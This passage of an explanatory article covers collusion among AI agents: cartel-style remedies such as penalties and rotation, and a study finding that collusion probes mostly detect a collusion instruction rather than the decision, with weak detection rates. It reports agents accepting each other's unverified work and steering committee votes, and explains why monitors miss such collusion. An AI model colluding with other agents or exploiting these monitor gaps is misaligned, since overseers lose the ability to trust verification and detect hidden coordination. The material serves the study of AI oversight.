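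Leniency works by making each conspirator afraid that another will confess first. In a European case against truck manufacturers, MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Most of the proposals for AI have little evidence so far, and the evidence on sanctions is mixed. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica and colleagues in which adding a penalty to the learning rule of simple pricing programs almost eliminated collusion. But in Cahyono's tests of three language models, a penalty of 10 points for each unverified acceptance had no significant effect on any of them. When a message also named the violation, collusion fell from 83% to 19% of episodes for one model but stayed above 80% for the other two.

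Cahyono's results also bear on staff rotation. When one agent was replaced with the rewards switched off, the newcomer followed the rule, which ended mutual acceptance. The remaining agent, however, still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99% of its verdicts. With the rewards on, the newcomer soon learned to accept unverified work too. To be effective, rotation would have to remove both agents' memories and the incentive.

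Some features of AI have no close human parallel. A banned firm cannot easily return under a new identity, but a developer can copy a banned agent or alter it slightly and redeploy it. Sealed bids work against cartels because a member can secretly undercut its partners, but two copies of one model may predict each other's choices well enough that hiding their messages from each other makes less difference. Idowu and colleagues also warn that heavy penalties could discourage useful cooperation, which is hard to distinguish from collusion.

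### What collusion detectors detect

Another approach is to look for collusion inside the models using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading and writing). Published probes had seemed to detect colluding agents almost perfectly. In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman reported in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that these probes mostly detect whether an agent has been instructed to collude.

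In Mohsin and Rahman's main test, a committee of three to eight agents discusses a case for four rounds and then votes. Some agents receive a private instruction to steer the vote towards a particular option. In earlier tests, every agent given such an instruction had followed it, so a probe could score well just by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused to follow it.

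Mohsin and Rahman measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen colluder higher than a randomly chosen non-colluder. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A published probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. Another detector, which they rebuilt, flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. A probe trained with refusers as examples of innocent agents scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the model's input text.

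The timing of earlier tests also made detection look easier than it is. A simple rule that looks for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Reading the discussion did not help much either, since in 57% of attempts no colluder had argued publicly for the option.

The activations seem to contain some trace of the decision itself. When agents with identical instructions were free to join or refuse, a probe trained on their choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. In another test, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into the agents' weights and gave them no instruction, and the probes scored 0.995. They acknowledge that this result may partly reflect other traces of the training.

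The probe trained on free choices is still a weak alarm. It caught 45% of collusion attempts when set to raise a false alarm for 1% of innocent committees. If one committee in a thousand colluded, a developer monitoring 100,000 committees would get 45 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The agents that Shi and colleagues studied would be even harder for the published detectors to catch, because those agents learned from accurate feedback to approve each other's work, without any instruction to collude that a probe could detect.
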